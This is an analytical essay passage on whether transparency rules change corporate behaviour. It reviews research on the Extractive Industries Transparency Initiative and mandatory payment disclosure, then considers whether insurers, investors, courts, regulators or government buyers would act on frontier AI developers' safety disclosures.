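Penalties can make a company disclose, but disclosure may not improve anyone's conduct. The largest body of research on whether it does is about EITI. In 2017 Siri Rustad, Philippe Le Billon and Päivi Lujala reviewed the evidence on three groups of EITI goals. They concluded that EITI had done well at establishing itself and promoting transparency as a norm, and fairly well at setting up reporting and national groups. They found much less evidence that it had improved development in member countries.

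Benjamin Sovacool and colleagues used data from 1996 to 2014 to compare the first 16 compliant countries with their own earlier records and with other countries, on eight measures such as corruption, the rule of law and income per person. On most measures, the 16 countries did no better after becoming compliant than before, and no better than the other countries.

Other studies disagree in part. *Critical Reflections on 15 Years of the Extractive Industries Transparency Initiative (EITI)*, which introduces a collection of research on the subject, summarises several:

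| Study | What it examined | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Corrigan | EITI members' corruption and income | No significant effect on control of corruption, but higher income per person |
| Villar and Papyrakis | Corruption in Zambia | A significant fall, mainly in the early stages |
| Malden | Companies' spending on mineral exploration | Members became more attractive to investors |
| Öge | Civil liberties in Azerbaijan and Kazakhstan | No improvement after joining |

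Investors may therefore have responded to EITI more than officials did. This would fit Corrigan's results, since investment can raise income even if corruption stays the same.

Countries choose whether to join, which is a problem for all these comparisons. Magno and Gatmaytan, in the same collection, found that countries were more likely to meet EITI's requirements if they were seen as corrupt and had weak rule of law, perhaps because their governments wanted a better reputation. Countries with greater political freedom were also more likely to comply. EITI could therefore look useless because of the first pattern or effective because of the second.

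Suppose that countries joining EITI improve from 30 to 34 on a 100-point scale of honest government, while other countries improve from 45 to 46. EITI looks harmful if we compare final scores, because members score 12 points lower, but useful if we compare changes, because members gained three points more. But if the members had just elected reforming governments that would have gained those three extra points anyway, EITI had no effect.

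Corruption is also difficult to measure. Most cross-country scores depend on what experts and businesspeople believe, so a report that exposes stolen money can make a country look more corrupt even if it helps reduce corruption.

A law that requires disclosure avoids some of these problems, because companies don't choose whether to take part. In a 2020 study of oil, gas and mining companies, Thomas Rauter compared those that new laws, mainly in Europe, had forced to publish their payments to foreign governments with competitors that did not have to. The disclosing companies began paying host governments more, but invested less and won fewer licences than their competitors. This is better evidence that disclosure changes conduct than most of the research on EITI. It also suggests that companies not covered by disclosure rules can gain business from those that are.

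Disclosure is unlikely to change a company's conduct much if the information is old. *Critical Reflections* cites a Natural Resource Governance Institute review which found that the first 22 reports under EITI's 2013 standard generally contained data that was two years old. A tax payment from two years ago can still lead to a prosecution, but a safety report that late would often describe a model the developer had already replaced.

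Researchers will find it hard to run a similar study on frontier AI. California's rules took effect for all the large developers at once, so there is no obvious group of similar companies to compare them with. A before-and-after comparison could still show whether developers started running more tests, delayed more releases or strengthened more safeguards, but new models and public alarm about incidents would also affect those decisions.

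### Who would act on AI disclosures

A disclosure changes a developer's behaviour only if somebody uses it. Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025), in *AI Governance through Markets*, argue that insurers, auditors, business customers and investors could all do so. They use a standard formula for what an uncertain investment is worth:

value = expected return − (aversion to risk × uncertainty)

Suppose a bank expects to earn $10 million a year from using either of two models. The return on the first is uncertain by $8 million because its developer discloses little, and the return on the second by only $4 million because its developer discloses more. If the bank values a model at its expected return minus 50 cents for each dollar of uncertainty, the first is worth $6 million a year to it and the second $8 million. The bank would therefore pay up to $2 million a year more for the second model.

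However, the bank counts only its own losses. Errors in loan decisions cost it money, but it loses little if the same model helps a stranger make a pathogen. Tomei and colleagues acknowledge that their formula leaves out harm to others unless someone deliberately includes it. Customers are therefore likely to reward disclosures about reliability more than disclosures about catastrophic risk.

When insurers raised premiums on commercial buildings in risky areas, some owners installed new roofs to get a lower premium. An insurer could similarly charge a developer less for a verified safety report. But Tomei and colleagues note that insurers have trouble assessing opaque systems, and that many businesses rely on the same few models, so one flaw could lead to thousands of claims at once. Insurers would probably limit their cover for the worst disasters, and would then have little reason to study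 those risks.

Investors can demand more openness, though companies can usually refuse. In 2023 a resolution asking Chevron for a report on its taxes won 14.6% of the vote, according to ICCR (2023), an investor coalition that campaigns on social issues. A year later, the *Notice of Exempt Solicitation* for another shareholder campaign cited Chevron's departure from EITI as evidence that the company was retreating from transparency. Shareholders have even less power at Meta, where Mark Zuckerberg controls a majority of the votes.

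Courts can consider a false disclosure as evidence after someone has been hurt. This gives developers a reason to be accurate, but the victim still has to show that the model caused the harm, and a lawsuit filed after a catastrophe cannot prevent it.

Regulators are better placed to act early, because they can demand documents, test a model or restrict it before anyone is injured. They can also act on dangers to the public that no customer or shareholder would pay to avoid. They need staff who read the disclosures, and an independent body could help by pointing out which disclosures are doubtful.

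Governments are also large customers. If public agencies bought only from developers in good standing with the body, an expelled developer would lose those contracts. The body would then have a serious penalty even without the legal power to impose fines, although the government could remove that penalty by changing its purchasing rules.
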